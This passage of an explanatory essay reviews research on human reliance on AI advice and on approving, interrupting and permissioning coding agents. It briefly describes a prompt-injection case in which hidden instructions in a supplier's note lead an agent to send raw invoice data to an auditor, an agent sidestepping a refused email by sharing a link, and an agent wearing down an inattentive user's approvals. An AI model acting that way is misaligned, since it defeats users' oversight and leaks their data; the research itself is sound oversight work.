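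Guo and colleagues compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and can choose between the person's own answer and the AI's. They score decisions by their payoff, which in this example is one point for each right answer. Suppose the clerk follows the agent on 50 typed invoices and 20 handwritten ones, choosing at random within each kind.

| Quantity | Policy | Right out of 100 |
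|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Always follow the agent, since always following the clerk gives only 38 | 62 |
| Benchmark | Follow the agent on all 60 typed invoices and no others | 86 |
| Benchmark at the clerk's reliance level | Follow the agent on 70 invoices: all 60 typed and 10 handwritten | 80 |
| Actual performance | Follow the agent on 70 invoices: 50 typed and 20 handwritten | 66 |

The baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or never following it. The difference between the benchmark and the baseline, 24 points here, is the most anyone could gain by combining the two sets of answers. Guo and colleagues express each loss as a share of that difference.

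Reliance loss comes from following the agent too often or too seldom. The ideal decision-maker follows it 60% of the time. The clerk follows it 70% of the time, so she over-relies by Guo and colleagues' definition, which concerns the overall rate. Even if she followed it on the best 70 invoices, she would lose 6 of the 24 points (86 minus 80), a reliance loss of 25%. Discrimination loss comes from following the agent in the wrong cases, and it accounts for another 14 points (80 minus 66), or 58%. The remaining 4 points, or 17%, are her gain over the baseline.

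The split affects what her employer should do. Telling her to follow the agent less often could recover at most 6 points, but teaching her that it misreads handwriting could recover 14 more. Guo and colleagues admit that anything that reduces one loss will probably affect the other. For example, a clerk who learned about the handwriting would very likely also start following the agent less.

A clerk can have exactly the right reliance level and still do badly. If she followed the agent on 30 typed and 30 handwritten invoices, she would be right only 44 times. Her reliance loss would be zero and her discrimination loss 175%, which is above 100% because she does much worse than the baseline. If she and the agent were instead both no better than a coin toss, she would get about half of the invoices right at any reliance level, so it would make no sense to criticise her for following the agent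 too much.

### Three experiments, reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied this method to data from three well-known experiments. In the first, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants fell short of the baseline in almost every condition. We can infer little about their judgement from this, because the AI was so much better at the task that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little from seeing their answers in addition to the AI's.

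In the hotel data, people did better when they saw the AI's overall accuracy than when they saw a heatmap of the words that had influenced it. Reliance loss was similar in both groups, but discrimination loss was smaller in the group that saw the accuracy figure, which helps explain the difference. It's surprising that a single figure would help people decide which suggestions to follow. Guo and colleagues suggest that it gave people information about how the AI's answers relate to the truth, which the heatmaps didn't.

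In the second experiment, Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people questions from the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explaining the AI's answers didn't help further because it made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, and they achieved only a small part of the possible gain.

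Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues ran the third experiment, in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. One group saw the AI's prediction immediately, and the other made their own prediction first. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. According to Guo and colleagues, people who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. This seems to have brought them closer to relying on the AI at the right overall rate, without helping them tell when the AI was wrong.

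The size of the discrimination loss depends heavily on how much the ideal decision-maker knows, which Guo and colleagues estimate from the experiment's own data. If a case has features that no other case shares, such as the full text of a review, the data contain only one outcome for that combination, and the calculation treats that outcome as predictable. The ideal decision-maker then has something close to hindsight, and people are marked down for failing to predict outcomes that nobody could have predicted. Guo and colleagues object to case-by-case labels because they are unfair in the same way.

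They are aware of the problem and treat this estimate as an upper limit. For a lower limit, they group similar cases and show the ideal decision-maker only the group, as if the clerk knew that an invoice was handwritten but couldn't read the details. Their main conclusions held under both methods. Still, discrimination loss is more reliable for comparing two groups on the same task than for estimating how much better people could have done.

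### What a workplace would have to record

An experimenter can collect everything these measures need, but a firm rarely does. To split the clerk's losses as Guo and colleagues do, her employer would need to record her own answer to each case before she saw the agent's. It would also need a record of what she could see, enough similar cases to estimate whether she or the agent is usually right about them, and a value for each kind of mistake. The method also assumes that she read every suggestion and chose either her answer or the agent's, so it doesn't cover a clerk who pays $4,400 of a $4,800 invoice.

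The hardest part is often finding out what the right answer was. A bank learns whether a customer repays a loan only if it grants the loan. Jakubik and colleagues faced this problem even in their experiment, so the "right" decision on each loan application was partly a statistical estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Similarly, the clerk's firm may not know about forgeries it has paid.

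In a two-option task, whether the clerk does better than the agent alone depends only on her overrides, so the firm can find out by checking a random sample of them. If only about 16 out of 50 are justified, as in the used-car experiment, and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, she would have done better to accept everything. To estimate how many wrong suggestions she accepted, the firm also has to check some of the invoices that nobody has a reason to reopen because she and the agent agreed on them.

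## What moves people towards rejecting or accepting

Only about a third of the overrides in the used-car experiment were justified, but that figure doesn't explain why people rejected so many correct verdicts. The reason matters because the remedy for one cause can make another worse. Showing a clerk how often the agent has been right may help if she rejects its suggestions because she overrates her own judgement, but it may lead an overworked clerk to stop checking them altogether.

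### Confidence in one's own judgement

Lee and Moray proposed that people take manual control when their self-confidence exceeds their trust in the automation. This model implies that anything that raises self-confidence will lead people to reject more suggestions, even if it teaches them nothing about the aid. The thesis *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use* describes a small body of research on automation that people can switch on and off. In that research, trust and self-confidence together affected whether people used the automation, but its accuracy and the difficulty of the task did not.

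Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, gave 206 people data on past business school applicants and asked them to forecast each applicant's performance as a percentile among classmates. After each of 15 practice forecasts, participants saw their own forecast, a statistical model's forecast and the true result. They then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay in the next ten rounds. Depending on their group, they would earn a dollar for each forecast within 20 percentiles of the true result, a dollar for each within 5 percentiles, or an amount that rose as the average error fell.

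People paid under the generous rule chose the model less often than the others did. The rule gave them no reason to prefer their own forecasts, because it makes success easier for the model too. They were more confident in themselves than the others were (3.20 against 2.67 on a five-point scale) but about as confident in the model (2.84 against 2.73). In the paid rounds, participants' forecasts were off by 29 percentiles on average and the model's by 23.

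Showing people how their record compares with the aid's is a weak remedy. These participants had seen that comparison, as had the students in Dzindolet and colleagues' experiments who preferred to rely on their own answers to earn cafeteria coupons. The remedy also requires a set of past cases with known answers, which many workplaces lack.

### Seeing the aid make mistakes

The main finding of *Algorithm Aversion* concerns how people respond to a model after seeing its forecasts. In four more experiments with a total of 2,161 people, Dietvorst and colleagues varied what participants saw before they chose between a model and a human forecaster. The human was either the participant or an earlier participant. One group saw the results of the model's forecasts, another saw the results of the human's, a third saw both and a control group saw neither.

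People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it in all four experiments. In the first, average confidence in the model was about 3.1 out of 5 among people who hadn't seen its forecasts and about 2.6 among those who had. Seeing the human's forecasts reliably lowered confidence in the human in only one of the four experiments, although the human's errors were larger than the model's. Dietvorst and colleagues call this reluctance to use a more accurate algorithm "algorithm aversion".

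Someone who sees a model miss by 23 percentiles on average, and has never measured her own errors, can reasonably lose confidence in the model and think she may do better. People who saw both the model's and the human's forecasts had less reason to think so. Across all five experiments, 83% of them saw the model beat the human, yet as a group they were among the least likely to choose it.

Lower confidence in the model only partly explains why people chose the human instead. After seeing the model's mistakes, people were about equally confident in both, and most of those who rated the two equally chose the human. They seem to have wanted the model to be clearly better before they would use it.

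One remedy is to tell people in advance where an aid tends to fail. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which warnings and endorsements helped people adjust AI forecasts for unusual cases. If the clerk knows that the agent misreads handwriting, one misread delivery note needn't make her doubt its work on typed invoices. But somebody has to find out where the agent fails. And if warnings appear on too many invoices, she will learn to ignore them, as people do with false alarms.

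### When people prefer an algorithm's advice

Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported what looked like the opposite result. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then showed everyone the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Some were told that the advice came from an algorithm, and others were told that it was the average guess of earlier participants. The weight of advice was 0.45 in the algorithm group and 0.30 in the other group.

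The label had a similar effect when people forecast how high songs would rank in the charts (0.37 against 0.21) and how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). When participants in a further experiment could choose their adviser, 39 of 52 picked the algorithm over another participant. Logg and colleagues described the attraction experiment to 119 researchers, many of them specialists in judgement and decision-making, who on average wrongly predicted that people would give more weight to human advice.

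The two sets of results are compatible. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. The control groups in Dietvorst's experiments had not either, and they chose the model more often than the human. Logg and colleagues point out that later writers often cited *Algorithm Aversion* as proof that people generally dislike algorithms, when it was about the effect of seeing an algorithm make mistakes.

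Whether people follow an algorithm's advice also depends on the alternative. Most of Logg's experiments compared an algorithm's advice with another person's, whereas a clerk usually compares the agent's suggestion with her own opinion. Logg and colleagues tested whether this difference matters by asking 403 people to rank US states by number of airline passengers, a task borrowed from Dietvorst. Participants preferred the algorithm less strongly when the alternative was their own estimate. People give almost everyone's advice less weight than their own views, so when they reject an algorithm's advice, it may have little to do with its being an algorithm.

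More recent work suggests that the answer depends on the kind of task. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) cites evidence that people are more averse to algorithms in subjective tasks that seem to need human insight. One reason, according to *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), is that people think algorithms overlook individual circumstances. Logg's result for romantic attraction seems to contradict this, but her participants were predicting a stranger's rating. When people want a book or a joke for themselves, they tend to rely on friends rather than algorithms.

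*Who's Sense is This?* (2026) suggests that the stakes explain the difference. On this view, people avoid algorithms when a poor decision could do harm, as in university admissions, and welcome them when little depends on the result, as with pop songs. The two papers it compares don't support this. Dietvorst found the same aversion in the airline task, where participants could earn a bonus of at most a dollar, and people tended to choose the admissions model when they hadn't seen its forecasts. Stakes may still matter, since *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* cites other research finding that ethical concerns made people more reluctant to accept automated advice on high-risk decisions.

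Individuals also differ. *In Praise of Computation* offered people a simple choice between a human and an algorithm in various settings, and about half preferred each. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not move. An average can therefore show neither aversion nor appreciation even though most people have a clear preference.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from studies in which people received a number or a short recommendation, in a format the experimenter had fixed. An agent that can answer questions about its suggestion gives people more information for judging it and more chances to notice a mistake.

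### Wanting control

Some people turn down a good algorithm because using it means having no say in the result. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested this in three studies by letting some participants alter the model's forecasts. Those participants were considerably more likely to choose the model than people who had to take its forecasts as they were. This held even when they could make only small changes, and tightening the limit hardly reduced the effect, so they seem to have cared more about having some control than about how much they had.

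The drawback of this remedy is that many of the changes people make will worsen a good forecast. A tight limit on the size of each change also limits the damage. If the clerk can change the agent's figure by at most 2%, she can't move a $4,800 payment by more than $96. That would be a sensible rule for forecasts of next month's spending but a poor one for invoices, where the whole bill may be forged.

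### Expertise and drug alerts

Professionals have more reason than most people to trust their own judgement, and they sometimes trust it too much. In Logg's last experiment, national security professionals who regularly make forecasts gave an algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate. But experts can also stop checking a machine that usually works, as the automation research below shows.

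Doctors' responses to drug alerts show how hard it is to judge professionals by how often they override suggestions. When a doctor enters a prescription, software may warn that the patient is allergic to the drug or that the dose is too high for someone with weak kidneys. In a 2014 study, *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Karen Nanji and colleagues examined 157,483 such alerts. Clinicians overrode 52.6% of them. Reviewers read the records for a sample of the overrides and judged an average of 53% appropriate.

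The average conceals a large difference between kinds of alert.

| Alert | Overridden | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 78.0% | 12% |

Clinicians overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts almost equally often, but they were usually right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney alerts. If a hospital told them to override less, prescriptions would get better for patients with weak kidneys and worse for patients whose records list an allergy that no longer matters. The hospital would do better to make the kidney alerts harder to dismiss and remove the least useful allergy alerts, though this would mean occasionally missing a real allergy.

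The 53% figure is just above break-even only if both kinds of error are equally harmful. Dismissing a correct kidney alert could injure a patient, while following an unnecessary one may only mean prescribing a second-best drug. The reviewers judged whether each override was reasonable given the record, but did not assess whether the patient was harmed.

### Attention under workload

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, covers two causes of acceptance. Complacency means monitoring a machine less closely than one should, typically because manual tasks compete for attention. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output instead of looking for oneself. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't report it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction.

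Parasuraman and Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias come largely from how people allocate attention. Each time someone skips a check and nothing goes wrong, they have a little more reason to skip the next one. Parasuraman and Manzey found both in experts as well as novices. Practice alone did not remove complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which also affected teams.

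Linda Skitka measured both kinds of error in a report for NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, keeping it on target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map never were.

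The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. For six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these six instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

Excessive trust can't easily explain this, because the students thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was right 94% of the time. They could have checked every instruction by looking at another part of the screen, but they were busy with a joystick task, and looking away made that task harder.

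The students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall, 88.7 out of 100 compared with 83.7 for those without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly and lost about six on the 12 it got wrong. At those rates, the aid would do more harm than good only if it were wrong about more than one event in five. Automation bias is hard to remove because relying on the aid helped on average, and students who checked everything might have had less time for the joystick.

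### The cost of checking

The same trade-off applies when people have only one task, because thinking takes effort. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, an article in Communications of the ACM, reports that an analysis of more than 100 studies found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across many kinds of tasks. It also describes a survey in which people said they relied on AI more when they were short of time or knew little about the subject.

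*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* tested whether making an AI's suggestions easier to check reduces over-reliance. In its experiments, 731 people had to find the way out of a maze with suggestions from a simulated AI, and some also saw an explanation. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve but the explanation made the suggestion easy to verify. They had little effect when checking the explanation took as much work as solving the maze. Paying people more for right answers also reduced over-reliance. Many people, then, missed the AI's mistakes because they had decided, more or less reasonably, that looking for them was too much trouble.

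Another approach is to slow people down and make them think before they can accept a suggestion. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested obstacles meant to do this, which they call cognitive forcing functions. Examples include a checklist, a timer and a requirement to answer before seeing the AI's answer. In an experiment with about 200 people, these obstacles led to better decisions than explanations did when the AI was set up to be wrong.

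Participants disliked the obstacles, and those who already enjoyed thinking hard benefited most. The obstacles also take time. If the clerk has to wait 30 seconds before approving each of her 300 invoices, the firm loses two and a half hours a day. Answering first also doesn't necessarily help people tell when the AI is wrong, as the arrest-prediction experiment showed.

A firm could reserve the delay for payments above a certain amount or to suppliers it hasn't used before. The clerk would lose less time, though errors in small routine payments would still get through.

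### Explanations and agreement taken as proof

Explanations can also increase acceptance without helping people check the answer. An experiment cited in Communications of the ACM found that adding explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. A fluent explanation may make readers feel they understand, which can keep them from checking. An explanation of why an invoice is genuine is little help to a clerk who can't compare the invoice with a delivery note.

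Agreement between sources is better evidence, provided they make different mistakes. If the agent's count and the warehouse's count are both 12 chairs, that number is probably right, but agreement between two agents that read the same misprinted delivery note adds almost nothing. Participants in the used-car experiment were swayed by agreement that was just as uninformative.

### A quiz competition with AI teammates

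In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) recorded how experts handle disagreement, explanations and visible mistakes in the same setting. In 24 matches, 23 experienced quiz players worked with 16 AI agents whose accuracy on the questions ranged from 30% to 80%. The players knew the agents only by nicknames, so they had to find out during play which ones were good.

One kind of question tested whether a team would delegate to an agent by letting it act on its own. A moderator read clues, starting with the hardest, and any player or agent could interrupt with an answer. If the answer was early and wrong, the team lost five points and its chance at the question. Teams could mute an agent to prevent this. The researchers recorded 387 delegation decisions.

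One agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence to a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat. The right answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it for the rest of the game. The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their agents than they would have by leaving them active throughout. But 73% of the mutings came later than was ideal. Another 18% came too early, by almost ten questions on average, which suggests that teams sometimes gave up on a useful agent after a few bad answers.

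A muted agent still made suggestions on the other kind of question, so teams could distrust its timing and still use its knowledge. On these questions, the players first agreed on their own answer, then saw suggestions from two agents, with confidence scores and explanations, and gave a final answer. Across 1,440 of these decisions, the players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%.

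Gor and colleagues report an under-reliance rate of 3.9%, which is the share of wrong first answers that a team kept although the right answer appeared in at least one agent's output. They also report an over-reliance rate of 1.7%, which is the share of right first answers that a team gave up. The error counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Situation | Errors | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
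| **First answer wrong, right answer available** | 39 | 998 | 3.9% |
| Team was confident | 30 | 178 | 16.9% |
| Team was unsure or had no answer | 9 | 820 | 1.1% |
| One agent gave the same wrong answer | 20 | 31 | 64.5% |
| Neither agent did | 19 | 967 | 2.0% |
| **First answer right** | 11 | 666 | 1.7% |
| At least one agent agreed | 3 | 604 | 0.5% |
| Neither agent agreed | 8 | 62 | 12.9% |

Under-reliance looks rare mainly because teams were unsure in 820 of the 998 cases and risked little by taking a suggestion. Confident teams kept a wrong answer 16.9% of the time, as Lee and Moray's model would predict.

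The 64.5% comes from only 31 cases, in which one agent repeated the team's wrong answer while the other gave the right one. Teams kept the wrong answer in 20 of them, which is more than half of the under-reliance in the competition. Some of this was reasonable, since two votes against one is some evidence. But in 21 of the 31 cases, the players had been confident before they saw any suggestions, and they kept the wrong answer in 17 of those.

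By contrast, the 1.7% rate for over-reliance is low because both agents agreed with the team's right answer in at least 359 of the 666 cases, so there was no wrong suggestion to follow. Excluding those cases raises the rate to at least 3.6%, about the same as for under-reliance. Gor and colleagues conclude that the teams were too cautious more often than too trusting. That is true of the number of errors, but hardly of the rates when both include only cases where a team could have made the error.

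The counts are not entirely reliable. A first answer can't be both right and wrong, but the counts for the two groups, 998 and 666, add up to 1,664, more than the 1,440 decisions reported. This discrepancy is far too small to explain the contrast between 64.5% and 2.0%, but small differences in the table may not mean much.

The agents' explanations influenced the players, though often for poor reasons. Players tended to pick explanations that contained quotation marks or repeated words from the question, neither of which was a strong sign that the answer was right. Better signs were an understanding of what the question asked and coherent reasoning. One feature, citing specific clues as evidence, predicted both the players' choice and the right answer. In one match, a team gave up an answer that one agent supported with 95% confidence and correctly switched to the other agent's answer, supported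 with 80% confidence, because that agent cited the text of the question.

When the agents disagreed, the share of cases in which teams picked the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the rounds. The teams learned from feedback that came within minutes, but a clerk who pays a forged invoice doesn't get feedback that quickly.

### Whether people with AI do better than either alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The causes of error described above help explain this result, which surprised many researchers. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, and results were better in tasks that involved creating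 content. The combination tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make results worse when the AI was better.

The used-car experiment fits this pattern, since its participants were right less often than the AI they could have followed. The quiz competition doesn't fit it, because players and agents together were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% for players alone and 59.4% for a randomly chosen agent. Together they also did slightly better than someone who always picked the right agent when either one had the answer (77.6%). Unlike most experiments with novices, the competition used questions meant to bring out different strengths in people and AI, and its players already knew enough to judge many of the suggestions.

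Attempts to improve people's responses have had mixed results. Among the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, interventions such as explanations made reliance more appropriate in seven, made it less appropriate in five and had no clear effect in six. These results would make sense if people err for different reasons, since an explanation that persuades a stubborn expert to accept a correct suggestion can also persuade a hurried novice to accept a wrong one.

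The quiz agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and current models are much more capable. As AI becomes more accurate, people have fewer mistakes to correct, so a person who keeps overriding as often as before will increasingly make results worse. The remaining mistakes will also be harder to catch, because people learn to stop checking after a long run of correct suggestions.

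## Approving, correcting and interrupting agents that act

The quiz agents gave one answer at a time, so a team could judge each answer on its own. An agent doing a longer task takes many actions, and each may depend on earlier ones. Suppose the clerk asks her agent to settle the month's supplier accounts. It has to read the invoices, match them with orders, write to suppliers about discrepancies, prepare the payments and send the totals to an auditor. She can approve every action, approve a plan at the start, give standing permission for some kinds of action, watch the agent and interrupt it, or undo the result.

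### Five roles for the person

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* ranks agents by the role their design leaves to the user. It treats autonomy as a design choice, since a developer can make even a very capable agent consult its user before every action.

| Role | In the clerk's case | How she can change the agent's work |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | She plans the work and asks the agent to match one invoice with its order | The agent takes no action that she hasn't requested or approved |
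| Collaborator | She and the agent agree on a plan and divide the invoices between them | She can edit the plan and take over any task |
| Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks for her views along the way | She can pause it and ask for changes, but may not be able to take over |
| Approver | The agent contacts her only if it needs a password or her consent to a large payment | She can give or refuse what it asks for |
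| Observer | The agent settles the accounts alone and keeps a log | She can only switch it off |

If the clerk approves every action, she stays close to the operator's role. If she approves a plan instead, she is a collaborator if she can also take over the work and a consultant if she can't. If she gives the agent standing permission for most actions, she is an approver and hears only about the exceptions.

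These roles describe what the design allows, which may differ from what the person does. A clerk who must approve every payment but clicks "approve" without reading has no more influence than an observer. *Levels of Autonomy* raises this rubber-stamping as an open problem. It adds that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's might gradually get an inattentive user to approve risky actions.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

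According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, such as requests to run a command, but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic argues that the high approval rate for permission prompts suggests many users click through them by reflex.

The approval rate alone doesn't show whether users review prompts carefully. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and the rest are fine, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them, which is more than Claude Code's users do. Someone who approves everything without looking approves just one more prompt in 1,000, but it is the dangerous one. The users' 3% rejection rate doesn't show how careful they are either, because those 30 rejections in 1,000 may not include the dangerous prompt.

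The contrast with plans is also hard to interpret. It shows that users don't click through everything, but plans may need changing more often than commands. Rejecting a plan can also be a way of adjusting it, if the user asks for a different approach and approves the new version.

### A planted command

A better test is to show people a dangerous request and see whether they stop it. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. About 17% stopped it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

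If the testers had rejected prompts at random, at the 3% rate of ordinary users, they would have stopped about 32 of the planted commands. They seem to have noticed some of the danger, but late in a long session they did little better than chance. This fits habituation, in which people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

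The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and this may have made them more careful than usual. But the code wasn't theirs, so they had little to lose, and they could reasonably assume that a test environment was safe. It is hard to tell which effect was larger. Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the result when it replaced most prompts by default with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

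Even if developers stopped three times as many such commands in their own projects, they would still approve about 59% of them. The software developer Simon Willison, commenting on Anthropic's announcement, agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely.

Independent evidence also suggests that people approve many actions without much scrutiny. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewing the code can't replace reviewing the actions, because a command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the code.

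Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to say they often approved some type of action without close review (70%, compared with 43% of other developers). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions. The figures are self-reported, so they may understate how often people approve actions without close review.

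### What the person can see

People may approve harmful actions because the prompt is uninformative, as well as through inattention. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in actual products show a raw command on a single line. People often can't judge a command from that alone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found uninformative prompts in 31 of them. One example is a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine but allows any code in the script to run.

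A harmful action can also look harmless when the problem lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note mislead the agent into copying raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. Neither the recipient nor the file name would make the user suspicious.

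Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting such requests. Eighty volunteers, 20 for each display, made 12 decisions each. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
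| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it around the consequence may have helped further, but after statistical adjustment the effect could plausibly range from 20 percentage points fewer forbidden approvals to 4 points more.

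The better prompts would look less worthwhile in ordinary work, where far fewer than half of the requests are forbidden. Suppose again that one request in 1,000 is forbidden. At the rates in the table, replacing the short description with the consequence display would make people 31 percentage points more likely to stop that request, but it would also add nearly five hours to the 1,000 decisions and lead people to refuse about 58 more legitimate requests. People who seldom saw a forbidden request would probably refuse fewer legitimate ones, but they might also catch fewer forbidden ones. The clerk's firm could reasonably reserve such detailed prompts for actions that would do serious damage, such as sending financial records outside the company.

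### How often to ask

An agent can ask for approval of a plan instead of every action. The clerk then makes one substantial decision instead of dozens of small ones, but the plan can't cover everything that happens later. A plan to "send the auditor the totals" would have looked fine to the clerk, even though the agent later put raw invoices in the file.

Agents can also stop at checkpoints during the task. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise agents and found that they usually responded to errors in the same way. They looked at the result, went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the work. The expected time for each stretch of work is therefore roughly

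time to confirm the result + chance of an error × (time to find it + time to correct it + time to redo the work)

Checking more often adds confirmations but leaves fewer steps to search and redo after an error. Suppose the agent's task has 20 steps and it gets each one right 95% of the time. The clerk takes 20 seconds to confirm a result and 10 seconds to inspect a step, and the agent takes 30 seconds to redo one. The expected times below exclude the time to correct errors, which she has to spend in any case.

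| When the agent asks | Chance of an error before each check | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 64% | 311 seconds |
| After every five steps | 23% | 190 seconds |
| After every step | 5% | 440 seconds |

This is a simplified version of Zhou and colleagues' model, which allows each step to have its own error rate and searches for the best places to stop. The figures here also assume that the agent redoes work correctly. In an experiment with 48 people and simulated agents, using the model's checkpoints reduced completion time by 13.54% compared with confirming only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the model's checkpoints.

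The model assumes that people notice an error when the agent asks them to check. Anthropic's planted commands suggest that people often don't, and that they notice errors less often as the number of prompts grows. It may therefore be better to have fewer checkpoints than the time calculation implies, with more information at each.

A refusal can also be ambiguous. If the clerk won't let the agent email report.csv, it may try to share the file through a link, because she rejected only the email, not sharing the file in general. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that agents let users specify whether they are rejecting one action or a whole approach. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may approve out of fatigue.

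### Standing permission

Many people eventually tell an agent to stop asking for permission. Users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex can approve an action once or allow that type of action for the whole session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether. The risk is that a rule also allows actions the user didn't have in mind. In 80 of the 290 reports of damaged files, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking.

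Writing rules in advance doesn't necessarily give people more control. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. A second group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For a third group, a model decided which actions to ask the person about.

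People who decided on every action blocked 60% of the unrequested ones, while those who wrote rules blocked only 40%. Only 15 unrequested actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The rule writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later, and they then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they saw.

It isn't clear why people who had written rules were more willing to approve. Those who chose "never" for a category didn't see its prompts, so more permissive people answered them, but the 40% figure already counts everything the "never" rules blocked. Some of the difference may come from recruitment, since Yan assigned later participants only to the rules group. Some of the unrequested actions were also probably welcome. For example, everyone in the rules group who was asked about calling the airport to confirm the flight approved the call,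 as did 88% of those who decided on every action.

The rules reduced the number of prompts per person from 18 to about 11. But when Yan included the time spent writing the rules, the total time wasn't reliably shorter.

### Watching and interrupting

People who switch off permission prompts may still watch what the agent does. In its February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that new users let Claude run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (continuous stretches of its work), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

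Automatic approval and interruptions can both rise because a person who reviews every action before it runs seldom needs to interrupt. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla each supervise 40 actions, one of which is a mistake. Anna reads every prompt, approves 39 and refuses the mistake. Ben turns on automatic approval, watches the screen and interrupts when he sees the mistake. Carla turns on automatic approval and doesn't watch. Anna accepted 97.5% of the actions in advance, and Ben and Carla accepted 100%. Ben and Carla have the same acceptance rate even though only Ben stopped the mistake, while Anna and Ben have different rates even though they both stopped it.

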